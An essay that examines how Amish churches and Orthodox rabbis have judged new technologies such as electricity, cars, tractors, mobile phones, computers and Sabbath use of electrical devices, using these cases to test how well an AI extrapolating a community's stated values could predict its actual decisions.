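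Practice has since moved closer to the principle. Amish people in some settlements now run equipment such as fans, cash registers and copy machines on batteries, according to Elizabethtown College, and some use solar panels to power household appliances. Many shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine. One minister, quoted by Peaceful Societies, applied the idea behind the grid rule to compressed air, remarking that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television with an air compressor.

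The Amish, at least in Lancaster County, probably arrived at their principle for refusing grid electricity after they had already refused it. The principle was more than an excuse, because it then helped them decide later cases. An AI that had read only modern Amish explanations might predict quite well how the Amish treat compressed air, but it would probably be wrong about why the great-grandparents of today's Amish refused the grid.

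Even a principle that members accept may not settle the next case. In the 1980s, Amish churches in northern Indiana argued over refrigerators that run on kerosene. Ems retells the story from a 1992 study by Cong. Most members favored the refrigerators, some leaders objected, and many churches adopted them. One conservative bishop was forced out, and a small group left for southern Michigan. A kerosene refrigerator can't power anything else, so the principle about unlimited supply gave no reason to refuse it, but this didn't persuade the objectors. According to Cong, churches accepted the refrigerators because they could be seen only inside the house and didn't change the visible signs of Amish identity, such as buggies, plain clothes and horses in the fields.

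Some Amish reversed the electricity decision for themselves by leaving the Old Order. A group of reformers separated from the Lancaster Old Order in 1966, partly over technology. A former member writes on the website Amish Heritage that the group connected to the public grid when it separated. The group later disbanded. An introduction to Schrock's *The New Order Amish in Lancaster County* quotes a source who said that some members joined other churches or moved away, and a few returned to the Old Order. Electricity might have weakened the group, as conservatives could conclude, but so might the Sunday schools and mission work that the reformers also wanted.

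### The car

The early arguments about cars are better recorded. When the Lancaster Amish banned car ownership, cars were expensive and unreliable, and people bought them mostly as luxuries, so the ban was easy to defend as a rule against pride. By 1940 many farmers with good incomes considered a car an absolute necessity, and the pride argument was harder to make. Kollmorgen observes that the defense of the ban had changed as circumstances changed.

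The new defense concerned young people. A young man in a buggy could still visit a pool hall, but his parents and ministers used the same roads and would soon notice. With a car he could go where nobody knew him. More recent explanations are broader. Elizabethtown College says that cars would fragment the community by weakening local ties, while horses keep it in one place.

Kollmorgen's own evidence supports this last argument. Amish and Mennonites who adopted cars tended to sell their expensive land in the middle of the settlement and move to its edges or beyond, since they could drive back to see friends and relatives. Those who kept horses stayed or moved inward, which raised the price of land at the center. The ban did hold people together, but its first defenders don't seem to have argued for it on these grounds. The Amish may have found a better reason for the rule after adopting it.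 A community could learn from its own rules in this way without changing its values. It would still be a mistake to treat a benefit that people noticed later as a reason for the original decision.

The rule banned owning and driving cars, but members could hire a car and driver for special trips and emergencies, though not for pleasure. Non-Amish farmers complained that people whose church condemned cars should also refuse to ride in them. Nolt's distinction between using and owning is a reasonably good answer to that complaint, but allowing use also made the ban easier to live with. Relatives could live 20 or 25 miles apart, and hard roads could ruin a $100 to $200 horse in 12 to 18 months, so the ban might not have lasted without hired cars.

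The ban also survived because of how Amish churches vote. Kollmorgen explains that a majority in a district couldn't settle a question about sin. If most members decided that cars don't cause pride, the rest would still believe they do and would not compromise. The church then had to keep the rule or split, so a ban could remain after most members had stopped supporting it. An Amish church's current rule shows what nearly all members accept, which may not be what most would choose.

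The Old Order Mennonites split repeatedly over cars, and Kollmorgen describes the usual sequence in groups that accepted them. At first a church allowed only open cars without ornament, and members could not drive them for pleasure. Then it allowed closed cars if the owner painted the polished nickel black. Eventually it stopped stressing the paint and became more lenient about pleasure trips. After churches made concessions on cars, tractors and English-language services, men's beards grew shorter, some men bought store suits, and women began to wear printed fabrics.

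The Old Order Amish saw this around them and took it as a warning. It looks like value drift, because car owners gave up the black paint that was meant to preserve humility. But the groups that accepted cars were already more liberal, and they might have changed how they dressed even without cars.

### The tractor and the steel wheel

In 1940, Lancaster Amish farmers could own tractors but use them only for belt power, where a belt from the engine of a stationary tractor drives another machine. They used horses for fieldwork.

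When the church adopted this rule, its members argued that a tractor packed down the soil, couldn't reach the corners of a field, wasted land at the edges, cost too much and lost its value faster than a horse. These objections were practical, and reasonable given the large, clumsy machines of the time, but none concerned humility or separation. Kollmorgen suggests that the tractor's flaws made the principle of nonconformity to the world easy to apply.

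Tractors then improved, and by 1940 many of the arguments against them were obsolete. Farmers with tractors were renting extra land, which alarmed the Amish because they needed more farms for their children. Neighbors alleged that one Amishman got around the rule by renting a house to a tenant who owned a tractor and did much of the fieldwork with it. The church kept the rule, but if soil and cost had been the real reasons, it should at least have reconsidered.

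An Amish bishop in Illinois gave Nolt a different reason in 2015. He said that people are bound by human limits, and that a farmer has to stop when his horse gets tired, while a car or tractor can go all day. This reason follows from Amish values much more directly than the argument about soil does. It would also count against running a tractor all day at the barn for belt power, which the Lancaster church allowed.

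The Groffdale Conference Mennonites formed their own church in 1927 because they disagreed with Bishop Horning's endorsement of the car, according to *Who Are the Wenger Mennonites?*, the opening chapter of Kraybill and Hurd's book. They refuse cars but use tractors in the field, only if they have steel wheels instead of rubber tires. The usual explanation is that a tractor with rubber tires is comfortable and fast enough for trips to town, so it could gradually replace the buggy. On this account, a tractor with steel wheels still plows well but is unappealing for long trips.

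Early tractors had steel wheels, and rubber tires became common only in the 1930s, so the steel-wheel rule at first kept members to an older design. A farmer who buys a modern tractor now has to replace its wheels. This change removes the use the church objects to and keeps the one farmers need, so the church doesn't have to choose between its values and its members' incomes.

If the Amish also feared that people would use tractors as cars, the two groups addressed the same concern differently. The Amish restricted where farmers could use tractors, and the Mennonites required steel wheels. Their shared values would explain why both wanted a limit, but not which limit each chose. Steel wheels also make a Groffdale farm easy to recognize, so even this rule, which fits its purpose unusually well, helps set the group apart.

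### Decisions that nobody wrote down

Historical records are most useful for establishing the order of events. They show that the Lancaster Amish banned electric lights before power lines arrived, and that the tractor rule outlasted the first arguments for it. They also document reversals that later members may have forgotten. In colonial times, Amish churches forbade members to borrow money from outsiders or take part in elections. Both rules had lapsed by 1940, and buttons, once forbidden, had appeared on work clothes. Kollmorgen called such changes "strategic retreats" and judged that borrowing and voting had done little to weaken the Amish separation from the world.

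Motives are much harder to establish. The Old Order Amish kept few written records, and the Mennonite telephone dispute is better documented largely because Jonas Martin's letters survive. Amish churches handled discipline in closed meetings of baptized members. Kollmorgen couldn't find out how many people approved of the car ban because they didn't discuss it freely with outsiders, and some of his best stories about hidden devices were secondhand. Even complete minutes wouldn't show whether the bishop with the flour mill protected his son out of principle or affection.

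The surviving records also overrepresent disputes. Lancaster Amish farmers took up tobacco planters and hay loaders, and their households used sewing machines and washing machines with small gasoline engines. Kollmorgen writes that they adopted the more usual farm implements as soon as these proved practical, and he describes no disputes over them. Perhaps Amish values plainly allowed these machines, or perhaps nobody thought to ask whether they did. If the values did settle such cases, historians would find little evidence of it, and the famous disputes over telephones and cars would make Amish values look less decisive than they usually were.

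## Fieldwork: how Amish churches judge mobile phones and computers

Amish building contractors began using mobile phones in the early 1990s, and their churches were still arguing about the phones when Steven Nolt and the communication scholar Lindsay Ems did their fieldwork. This gave them an advantage over researchers who rely on records of the 1910 telephone decision, because they could hear both sides before anyone knew which would win. They could also see what people did with the devices, which often differed from what their churches allowed.

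### How a district decides

Some plain churches leave decisions about technology to individual members. An essay published by Baylor University (2024) contrasts the Conservative Mennonite Conference, whose members buy mobile phones without consulting the congregation, with an Old Order Amish church whose members bring the question to the church.

An Amish district reviews its rules, the *Ordnung*, twice a year, before communion. Members mostly reaffirm old customs, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it. According to Nolt, anecdotes suggest that women's opinions sometimes decide the outcome. Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?* notes that the review favors older people's memory because the rules are unwritten. When members disagree, the bishop, ministers and deacon look for the most practical solution.

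Jameson Wetmore told Quartz that an Amish church usually discusses a technology after a member has started using it. He gave the example of a man who gets fed up with axes and starts using a chainsaw. His neighbors may give him stern looks, but no rule forbids it. At the next twice-yearly discussion, members ask whether they want chainsaws in the community. They talk about their values, and also a little about the man who already has one. If his reputation affects the decision, nobody could predict that decision from the church's values alone.

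Members also watch how new devices affect outsiders. When Wetmore asked an Amish man why he didn't use cars, the man asked whether Wetmore knew his own neighbors' names, and Wetmore did not.

The Old Order Amishman whose 2013 talk Amish America published describes a less orderly process. He says changes seldom get formal approval and instead come in gradually, often by default, while the ministers mostly try to keep what they have. He admits that members sometimes "compromise in order to keep the peace" and sometimes "get away with whatever we can." Individuals start most changes because they need something. In Lancaster County, farm prices doubled or tripled in less than 15 years, starting in the 1970s, and sons who couldn't afford a farm went into construction or small business, where they needed different tools.

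A bishop can't decide for the district, but he manages the agenda. He can delay the approval of a new technology or ignore it while members adopt it. By the time a device comes up for discussion, half the members may own one, so its opponents are the ones asking for a change and bear the burden of proof, whatever the formal procedure. Two districts with the same values and knowledge could therefore have different rules for years because one bishop raises problems sooner, which is an example of what Yudkowsky calls spread.

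Kevin Kelly's *Amish Hackers*, published in The Technium, gives the bishop a larger role. In Kelly's account, an enthusiast asks the bishop for permission to try a gadget, and the bishop agrees on condition that the enthusiast give it up if it harms him or others. Family, neighbors and bishops then watch closely. Both accounts could be true of the same church, since a bishop who controls the agenda can allow a trial by saying nothing.

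Kelly also reports a reversal on credit cards. A few Amish people got them, presumably for business at first. Over time the bishops noticed overspending and crippling interest payments. Some farmers fell into debt, which also burdened the relatives who had to help them. After this trial period the elders ruled against the cards.

This verdict follows closely from Amish values, because one member's debt affects everyone in a community built on mutual dependence. But the church learned only from the trial that members would overspend, and an AI extrapolating Amish values would have had to predict that. Kelly heard the story secondhand and gives no place or date, so it is hard to say how widely the ban applied or whether it lasted.

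### Two analogies for the mobile phone

The first Amish contractors to use mobile phones were building houses in new developments that had no landlines yet. Kelly heard an anecdote that the first to ask permission were two contractors who were also ministers. The bishops were reluctant, and suggested keeping the phones in the hired drivers' vans, so that the van would serve as a phone booth. One Amish man told Nolt that cell phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0'" because churches had already accepted landlines under certain circumstances.

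Supporters of mobile phones argued from this precedent. They said the phones were business tools, people used them away from home, and several subcontractors on a building site could share one. Churches had traditionally accepted landlines on much the same terms. The argument became more urgent around the 2009 recession, when businesses had to compete harder for customers.

Some members had objected from the start that people brought their mobile phones into the house in the evening and left them switched on. Then phones gained texting, cameras and, after 2007, fast internet access. Critics now said that mobile phones were only superficially like landlines. The internet was already taboo, partly because the Amish associated it with television, cinema and video games.

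Each side therefore had a precedent. Precedent alone couldn't settle whether a smartphone was more like a landline or a television, because someone first had to decide which features mattered.

One opponent answered that in a 2014 talk to teenagers in the Lancaster settlement. He was an Amish businessman who had given up his mobile phone, and the teenagers' parents, many of whom had mobile phones themselves, had asked him to speak. He warned about pornography and compulsive habits, though he conceded that the internet contained nothing humans hadn't known for thousands of years. His main argument was that people can't make consistently good choices without the church's help, and that a phone with internet access makes their choices private. On this view, the phone weakens the process the church would normally use to judge it.

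Anyone who understood Amish worries about self-reliance and knew what a smartphone does could have predicted this objection. Nolt thinks that phones would have gradually gained more acceptance across much of the Amish world if they had remained simple mobile telephones. If he is right, opinion hardened because the device changed while the values stayed the same, as the value-led account predicts. But the outcome is harder to predict from those values than the objection is. The parents who invited the speaker lived in his settlement and presumably shared his values, yet many of them still had their phones.

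### Phones that only carry calls

In 2015 Nolt visited districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania where members had replaced their mobile phones with a box, sold by companies such as Verizon and AT&T, that connects an ordinary cordless phone to a wireless network. The box can run on a battery and be carried between desks or to a building site, but it can't send texts, play video or open a web page. The districts conceded that members might bring a cordless phone into the house more easily than a landline, but it is bigger than a mobile phone and harder to hide. They had decided about telephones and the internet separately.

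On her first day of fieldwork, Ems encountered a similar device, the black-box phone, which connected a landline phone to the cellular network and drew power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A business owner she calls Joe had a prototype in a plywood box. About a hundred construction crews drove out of his settlement to work each day, and many members already had mobile phones. According to her account in the MIT Press Reader, several ministers wanted members to give these phones up. The ministers feared that private text messages could help people conduct affairs and that smartphones gave them access to pornography. They hoped that a crew with a black-box phone would no longer need individual phones.

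Someone who knew Amish values might have specified such a phone in advance, with calls only, a body that is awkward to move, and sound that everyone nearby can hear. The phone also looks like a bargain between ministers and contractors. Bargaining explains why there was a compromise, but not which features were removed. The values explain that, since contractors who cared only about convenience would have kept texting.

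The values don't determine exactly which devices to allow, though. A bishop and furniture maker whom Ems calls Leon said his people would have no problem with a plain mobile phone used only for work. He objected to phones with cameras and internet access, which he considered more of a toy than a tool. The ministers in Joe's settlement wanted even the simpler phones gone. The limits can also change again as devices gain features. Amish America's *The Amish "Black Box" Phone* reproduces an advertisement for a newer model that also handles faxes and prints emails.

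### The people Ems interviewed

Ems did fieldwork in two Indiana settlements between 2011 and 2014 and interviewed 34 Amish business and church leaders, according to her 2015 conference paper *Critical Making*. She also studied advertisements in a trade journal for plain businesses. She later developed the fieldwork into her 2022 book *Virtually Amish*.

Her first five interviewees were all ordained church leaders who owned businesses, and one of them introduced her to the other four. They lived in northern Indiana, and one told her that the church there accepts more technology than most. Some families had moved away to live more "restrained" lives, so some of the people most likely to refuse a phone had left before she arrived.

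Dirk Eitzen points out in his review of *Virtually Amish* that Ems mainly interviewed older men, and so learned little about how young people use phones. She also heard little from women, who have about half the votes. The men were business owners, who know best what they lose by refusing a device, so bargaining is probably more prominent in her material than it would be among farmers. They were also church leaders, which gave them a reason to describe their choices in terms of shared values.

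Some of the cases may be duplicates. In a 2014 article, a shop owner called Amos loses $200,000 because he and his partners have been underpricing their goods. In the 2015 paper, a man called Noah with a construction company has the same thing happen to him, described in almost the same words. Ems changed names and some details to protect people, so Amos and Noah are almost certainly the same man.

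In a review of *Virtually Amish*, Nolt (2023) suggests following these communities for longer. Ems mostly met people in the middle of a decision, so without a longer study it is hard to test whether they later endorsed what they decided.

Ems concludes that the Amish judge a device by whether it leaves people feeling useful and whether it strengthens the ties between them. Eitzen considers this idealized. He thinks the Amish rely less on principles than on a highly developed but largely intuitive sense of what will help or harm their communities. If he is right, extrapolating from stated values would be difficult, because what people say would leave out most of what they know.

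### Using without owning

After the $200,000 loss, Noah and his partners installed an offline computer to track their stock. Later they wanted more computers and a broadband connection. Noah was a minister and had to set an example, so a partner named Dan did the buying. Dan's father, a bishop who worked at the company, told them they couldn't keep going like that.

The partners then gave all the computers and software to an outside vendor with a Mennonite background in a handshake deal, but the machines stayed on the employees' desks. Noah explained that this followed the arrangement for cars. He found it a bit silly and still felt guilty about the computers. Ems asked whether the guilt might be meant as a daily reminder to use them sparingly, and he agreed that it might be. Because she suggested the idea, his agreement is weak evidence that anyone intended this.

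Another company sold about $1.9 million of used industrial equipment a year on an auction website. The Amish owner's church objected to the move online, but approved it after the owner brought in two non-Amish co-owners. These co-owners meet the staff about once a month to set goals and leave the daily work to them.

Nolt argues that people who don't own a thing give up control of it. This fits the auction company, whose owner gave up part of his business, fairly well, but it fits Noah's case less well. Noah's vendor could in theory take the computers away, but the company needed them and the vendor had an interest in its doing well. The arrangement copied the form of the car rule without much of its effect, so precedent explains Noah's solution better than the underlying value does. An AI that reasoned only from the concern about self-reliance might have approved the auctions and rejected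 Noah's handshake arrangement.

The distinction between home and work can also affect what a church allows. Many Amish groups object to photographs of people as graven images. Leon's church had nevertheless begun to allow photo identification, because members could no longer travel to Canada without a passport and he needed to go there for work. He still thought it wrong to hang family photographs at home. Someone going only by the religious objection would have predicted that the church would refuse passport photographs, since they are images too.

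Ems identifies three informal ways these communities guide the use of technology: leaders teach proper use, members model new arrangements on old ones, and proper use serves as a sign of belonging. These correspond roughly to values, precedent and boundary marking. According to Peaceful Societies' summary of his article, Wetmore also describes boundary marking, with the Amish keeping some technologies in order to look different from their neighbors.

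### When a refusal backfires

Wetmore's best example is how Amish communities responded to new milk regulations in the 1960s and 1970s. American dairy farmers now had to stir their milk constantly, chill it to a set temperature and deliver it every day, and Amish methods couldn't meet these standards. Some communities stopped selling milk and made cheese. Others kept selling milk and built refrigeration systems that ran on propane, to avoid needing the electrical grid. They refused to give up Sunday as their day of rest, so they arranged for local wholesalers to collect the milk early on Saturday and again that night.

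An outsider who knew Amish values could have predicted that the Amish would not compromise on the Sabbath. The choice between milk and cheese was much harder to predict, because both kept families on their farms.

A community that refused the equipment could also lose its farms. In Allen County, Indiana, churches permitted automatic milkers and bulk milk tanks only in the 1990s. By then most families had gone into construction, Erik Wesner writes in Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech*. He visited more than 80 percent of the settlement's homes in 2006 and can recall only a handful of dairy farmers. The Amish value farming partly because it keeps away worldly influences, which construction work brings closer. One of Ems's interviewees, a construction company owner, concluded that "Tradition isn't everything" after giving a similar account of his own settlement.

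If this is right, the churches applied their values to a wrong forecast, and better information would have changed their verdict but not their values. CEV is supposed to correct this sort of mistake. But land near Fort Wayne was expensive, and dairy farming there might have declined even with the milkers.

### Phones that nobody sees

Ems repeatedly met people who owned mobile phones against their church's rules. Noah, the minister, had a smartphone and a Facebook account. On a tour of one couple's house, she saw a phone charger attached to a car battery beside their bed, about five feet from the baby's crib. The couple no longer kept work and home separate, whatever their church had meant by a tool for work.

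Two of her informants said that people kept such devices out of sight to show respect for the community. The historian David Weaver-Zercher is not so sure, and in Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* he compares their explanation to being told that his son respects his values because he only breaks the rules when his father isn't looking. He describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but do little to stop business owners from using them, and the owners keep their use limited and discreet.

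Phones are harder to regulate than cars because they are easier to hide. Peaceful Societies reported in 2007 that Amish bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but didn't know who had one. A church can only enforce rules about things people can see, which may be one reason so many rules are about ownership, size and location. Churches differ in how much they rely on such rules. Eitzen writes that in the conservative districts of southern Indiana, compromises tend to become simple rules of behavior, whereas leaders in the north appeal to members' respect for tradition and hope they comply.

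When members secretly use forbidden devices, it is unclear whether the church's rule or their behavior should count as the verdict, and which better represents what they want. An AI could correctly predict that a church would forbid mobile phones and still be wrong about whether its members carry them. Weaver-Zercher tells of an Amish man who texts a distant friend constantly and wishes he didn't. "It's going to be the end of Amish life," the man said. The stricter rule seems closer to his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, than his own behavior is. The construction company owner also went against what his ministers taught, but he disagreed with it. He let their warnings about technology "go in one ear and out the other," and he believed that the devices did no harm if people used them properly.

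Opinions can also change. A printer in northern Indiana told Ems about a local merchants' association that put its brochure online about twenty years earlier. Several Amish businesses resigned in protest, including a bishop's. The bishop's business now has a website, through a son who isn't Amish. The bishop may have learned that a website does less damage than he feared, or he may have stopped minding. The printer sells websites to Amish businesses and so wasn't a neutral witness.

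### The plain computer

Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite with a machine shop near Ephrata, Pennsylvania, has sold computers to plain businesses since 2004. He described them in The Inquirer's *This Plain businessman started a computer service for the Amish* (January 2026). They have programs for writing, spreadsheets, accounting and technical drawing, but no internet connection, games or music. Every unit is the same, whereas fifty ordinary home computers, Hoover says, would have fifty different systems, and his children would use one in ways he knew nothing about.

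He designed the machine after a few meetings with businesspeople and never asked the church for permission, which he now thinks was probably a mistake. At an annual trade show for plain businesses, people lined up at his booth. He guesses he sells about 400 a year.

Some communities banned the machine because it was too close to an ordinary computer, and Hoover says he understands them perfectly. More often, a community accepted the machine, grew dissatisfied when Hoover refused to add programs, built its own version and eventually ended up on the internet. Nolt had already seen some of the intermediate steps in 2015. At least one Amish-owned company was building computers that could send email but had no web access, sound or video, and businesses in some progressive areas had filtered internet connections.

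Hoover and the communities that banned his computer both want their people to live separately from the world. Hoover made it because he fears that without such a tool his people will lose their small businesses and end up in large factories, surrounded by outsiders. The communities that banned it feared that the computer itself would lead them into the world. The value of separation explains why both sides worried, but not which danger is greater. Judging that requires a forecast, which was difficult even for people who knew these communities from the inside. Some communities later drifted onto the internet, which gives the bans some support, though these may have been the communities most eager for it anyway.

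Some people blame Hoover for selling computers at all, and others blame him because his computers don't do more. He expects worse trouble over smartphones. He says the Amish of Lancaster County have found loopholes that let them keep their smartphones, and although the leaders are working on the problem, he is "pretty sure there is going to be a big split."

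## Written rulings: electricity on the Jewish Sabbath

Unlike Amish churches, rabbis often write down the reasons for their decisions. When someone asks whether Jewish law allows a new device, a rabbi may publish a signed answer, called a *responsum*, that gives the sources, the argument and the verdict. Other rabbis then reply point by point, so a reader can often see where two rabbis who accept the same texts begin to disagree.

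Electricity on the Sabbath is an unusually well-documented case. Broyde and Jachter (1991), who surveyed the debate for a journal of Jewish law, put the number of monographs, responsa and books about it in the thousands. The Talmud has no direct precedent for it. Nearly all Orthodox rabbis agree that Jews may not switch on an electrical device between Friday evening and Saturday night, but they have never agreed on why.

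### Thirty-nine kinds of work

The Torah forbids work on the Sabbath but does little to define it. The Mishnah, a collection of laws from about 200 CE, lists thirty-nine primary categories of work, including sowing, building and kindling a fire. In a Talmudic passage reproduced by the podcast Madlik, one rabbi matches the categories to the labors of the Tabernacle, the portable sanctuary the Israelites built in the desert, while another matches their number to how many times the word for work appears in the Torah.

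Whether an act is forbidden on the Sabbath does not depend on how much effort it takes. In his lecture *The Melacha of Building and Its Philosophical Meanings*, Michael Abraham, an Israeli rabbi who studied physics, points out that someone could drag heavy benches around all day without breaking a Torah prohibition. Gathering produce into a basket takes much less effort, but it is one of the thirty-nine categories of forbidden work.

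To judge a new act, a rabbi looks for an old category that it resembles. If he finds one, the new act counts as a derivative of that category, and Torah law forbids it just as strictly. If he doesn't, the act may still fall under one of the prohibitions that the rabbis of the Talmud added. The distinction matters because later rabbis sometimes waive a rabbinic prohibition for illness or heavy financial loss, especially if the person performs the act in an unusual way. Intention also affects which kind of prohibition applies. Someone who pours water on a field to irrigate it breaks a Torah prohibition, but if he only wants to get rid of the water, he breaks a rabbinic one.

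As with the Amish, the rule leads to a verdict only with an extra premise, in this case that one act resembles another.

### From the light bulb to the fan

The incandescent bulb, in which current heats a metal filament until it glows, is the easiest case. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, ruled that heating a metal bar to temper it in water counts as kindling a fire, and most rabbis apply this to the filament. A minority follow a medieval critic of Maimonides who classed heating metal as cooking or as completing an object. Others argued that the prohibition is only rabbinic because nobody who turns on a lamp wants to change the metal. Most rabbis reject that argument and consider turning on the bulb a Torah-level violation.

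A fan has no glowing filament, so rabbis need another reason to forbid it. They have proposed several, and each has drawn objections, many from Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, a leading rabbinic authority in twentieth-century Jerusalem.

| Ground | Argument | Main objection | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kindling a fire | The switch makes sparks, or the power station burns more fuel | The sparks are tiny and unintended, and someone elsewhere is probably switching something off at the same moment | Usually rabbinic for sparks, Torah for fuel |
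| Creating something new | The Talmud forbids putting a new scent into clothes, and a switch creates a new current | The Talmud forbids only a few such creations, and people start and stop currents all day | Rabbinic |
| Completing an object | An appliance is useless without current, so switching it on finishes it | A finishing act has to be permanent or take great effort | Torah |
| Building | Current turns a useless wire or device into a working one | Switches are made to open and close, like doors | Torah |

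According to Broyde and Jachter, more authorities accept the second ground than any other. Yitzchak Schmelkes, a rabbi in Galicia, proposed it in the late nineteenth century. Its basis is weak, since most of the major legal codes omit even the ban on scenting clothes, as Abraham points out in *The Prohibition of Electricity on Shabbat*.

Some early authorities had another theory, that the wires already contained a kind of flame and a switch merely extended it. This gave them a reason to forbid electric light on the Sabbath, and gave some of them a reason to permit it on festivals, when Jews may transfer an existing flame but not create a new one. Later rabbis generally rejected the theory because the physics was wrong, but they still forbade electric light on the Sabbath on other grounds.

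### The Chazon Ish and the plasterer's pole

The most original ground for forbidding electricity on the Sabbath came from Avraham Yeshaya Karelitz, usually called the Chazon Ish after his main work. In *The Hazon Ish Wasn't Writing About Using Computers*, Dan Margulies translates the relevant passages and argues that the Chazon Ish was concerned with what the current does to the device. Popular summaries say he thought that closing a circuit "builds" the circuit, which Margulies considers a misreading.

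The Chazon Ish's argument starts from a Talmudic passage about two poles assembled from sections. Fitting a lamp's pole together firmly on the Sabbath breaks the Torah prohibition on building, but lengthening a plasterer's pole breaks only a rabbinic prohibition. Earlier commentators thought the difference was how tightly the sections fit. The Chazon Ish thought it was whether the object has one useful state or two. A lamp's pole is useful only when assembled, while a plasterer needs a long pole for high places and a short one for low places.

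He then compared an electrical device to the lamp's pole. The device can't do its job without current. Current gives the material its proper form, so switching the device on is like making a new one. In a letter to Auerbach, he described this as bringing the wire "from death to life."

Auerbach replied that a fan is designed to be off some of the time, and nobody considers it broken when it is off. He also asked how letting current into a wire differs from opening a water tap. The Chazon Ish answered that the connection awakens a power inherent in the wire. But he wrote that the matter depends on *shikul ha-da'at*, which Margulies explains as judicial discretion.

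Both men knew the same texts, but they disagreed about whether a fan that is off is more like a disassembled lamp pole or an open door. No experiment on a fan could have settled this. An AI extrapolating from these texts would face the same choice, and more information about electricity would probably not help.

According to a note by his son, which Abraham retells, Auerbach planned a chapter against the building argument for his 1935 book on electricity, before anyone had made the argument. The scholars who reviewed the work couldn't see why anyone would forbid electricity as building, so he left the chapter out. Shortly afterward, the Chazon Ish's view appeared, forbidding electricity for that reason. The reviewers would surely have predicted that he would forbid electricity, but they had thought his reason too strange to need an answer.

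### Auerbach's own verdict

Auerbach rejected all these grounds and concluded that the law forbids electricity only when it causes a forbidden act such as cooking or lighting a fire. In principle, a Jew could turn on a fan or use a telephone, but Auerbach would permit this only in cases of great need. In a passage translated in Current Jewish Questions' *Electricity in Jewish Law* (2013), he worries that most people would not understand the distinction and start turning lights on and off. He also thought that observant Jews should accept a tradition that nearly all rabbis had approved, and act as though Schmelkes were right.

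Auerbach followed a precedent that he thought rested on mistakes. This was consistent with his values, because respect for custom is a value in halakha. But an AI that reasoned as well as he did about the categories, and knew nothing about established practice, would have permitted the fan. To predict his verdict, it would have needed to know what other rabbis had already decided.

Very few rabbis go further and permit electricity in practice. Abadi (2025), a rabbi who also works in the energy business, does so in *Teshuva*, where he calls the prohibition imaginary. He lists about two dozen earlier authorities as evidence that there was never a consensus. But many of the rulings he cites concern festivals or hold only that the prohibition is rabbinic, and neither kind permits turning on a fan on the Sabbath. Outside Orthodoxy, *Electricity and Shabbat* (Nevins, 2012), a responsum that the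 Conservative movement's law committee approved by 17 votes to 2, considers both whether each use of electricity involves forbidden work and whether it violates the duty to rest.

### Whether the argument or the verdict came first

A responsum gives an argument for its ruling, but it doesn't show whether the author was persuaded by that argument or had already decided on the ruling. Abraham thinks the authorities found it obvious that electricity had to be forbidden, and then searched for a source. He doesn't mean this as criticism, because judges and scientists also start from intuitions that they later try to justify. Abadi criticizes this way of reasoning. As a young man he asked his study group whether they were learning Sabbath law to find the truth or to justify what they already did, and they admitted they were justifying what they did.

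The history of the debate gives this view some support, since the ban has remained even though several of the reasons for it have been abandoned. But rabbis have also used legal arguments to permit things. Opening a refrigerator lets in warm air, which makes the motor start sooner. Auerbach allowed it because the effect is indirect and unintended, and he pointed out that a ban would also stop people from opening a window near the refrigerator. Observant Jews in America generally open the door, even when the motor is off. His argument may have persuaded them, but a ban on getting food out of the refrigerator would also have been hard to live with.

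Even if the verdict came first, it may still have been based on the community's values. Abraham suggests that switching on electricity seemed too significant an act to allow on a day of rest. He notes that, on one reading of the Talmud, an act belongs on the list of thirty-nine because it is important. Electricity could then become a primary category, and a less important one, such as gathering produce, could become a derivative. This would reapply the test that produced the list instead of stretching its existing categories. Abraham concedes that no halakhic authority would accept the idea.

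Moshe Feinstein, a leading American authority, took a similar approach in 1976 to timers, which people set on Friday to operate appliances on the Sabbath. Tradition's *Unpacking the Iggerot* quotes him as writing that if timers had existed in Talmudic times, the Sages "would have forbade it," as they forbade asking a non-Jew to do the work. He feared that timers would allow every factory to run on the Sabbath.

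Of these rulings, this one comes closest to value extrapolation, because it relies on a judgment about what earlier people would have decided about a device they never saw. It had little effect. Broyde and Jachter found no other authority who took this approach, timers are now common, and Feinstein himself made an exception for lights. Abraham reads him as eventually retreating to the position that only what the Sages actually forbade is forbidden, but *Tradition* describes him as going on to suggest that timers might even break Torah law.

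Abraham had called Feinstein's argument an illegitimate way of deciding law. In *What Would the Sages Have Said About This*, a reader questioned this, noting that Modern Orthodox Jews use much the same reasoning to argue that the Sages would rule differently about women if they lived today. Such reasoning can therefore loosen rules as well as tighten them, depending on what people believe the Sages cared about.

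### When the ground matters

Even if every rabbi forbids the fan, it matters which reason is correct when a new device has only some of the fan's features.

YUTorah's *Electricity and Shabbat* explains that the usual reason for forbidding light bulbs doesn't apply to LED lights, because they have no glowing filament. Schmelkes's view is that switching one on breaks only a rabbinic prohibition, while the Chazon Ish's view makes it a Torah prohibition, because the lamp still goes from useless to useful. *Trigger Warning*, a 2025 YUTorah lecture on street and stairwell lights, treats most modern lights as a rabbinic matter. But *Using an LED Lamp for a Sick Person on Shabbat*, an online answer about whether an LED would be preferable for a patient, says the prohibition comes from the Torah "due to building."

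The difference is smaller in practice than in theory. According to Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, many rabbis who call the prohibition rabbinic still treat it like Torah law and withhold the usual exceptions. Other rabbis allow them. When a plague struck a kibbutz's chicken coop, Rabbi Shmuel David allowed members to telephone a veterinarian on the Sabbath if they used the phone in an unusual way. He reasoned, as a follower of the Chazon Ish could not have, that Auerbach was probably right that no prohibition applied. Even if Schmelkes was right, he added, a rabbinic prohibition could give way to prevent a great loss and the suffering of animals.

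Hearing aids raise a different question because the device is already on, and speaking to the wearer only increases the current. Nothing new is built, so the Chazon Ish's reason for prohibiting electricity shouldn't apply. Whether Schmelkes's reason applies depends on whether someone may add perfume to clothes that are already scented, and authorities disagree about that. Auerbach allowed people to speak to someone wearing a hearing aid, but Feinstein allowed it only in extenuating circumstances.

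The Chazon Ish's position is harder to apply to computers. During the pandemic, several Sephardi rabbis in Israel permitted video calls for isolated people at the Passover meal. Margulies, writing afterwards, argues that a transistor is like the plasterer's pole because it is useful both on and off. A computer left running is also never "dead." So even if the strictest view about switching on a computer is right, using one that is already on may not break any Torah-level prohibition.

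Sensors can operate a device when nobody wants them to. Sefaria's *Echo and Alexa* includes a news report about a couple who said they couldn't leave their holiday flat on the Sabbath because leaving turned on a light in the shared hallway. The report attributed this to a ban on "creating fire." That explanation wouldn't apply to LEDs, so the couple would need a different reason to stay inside if the hallway had them.

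### The KosherSwitch

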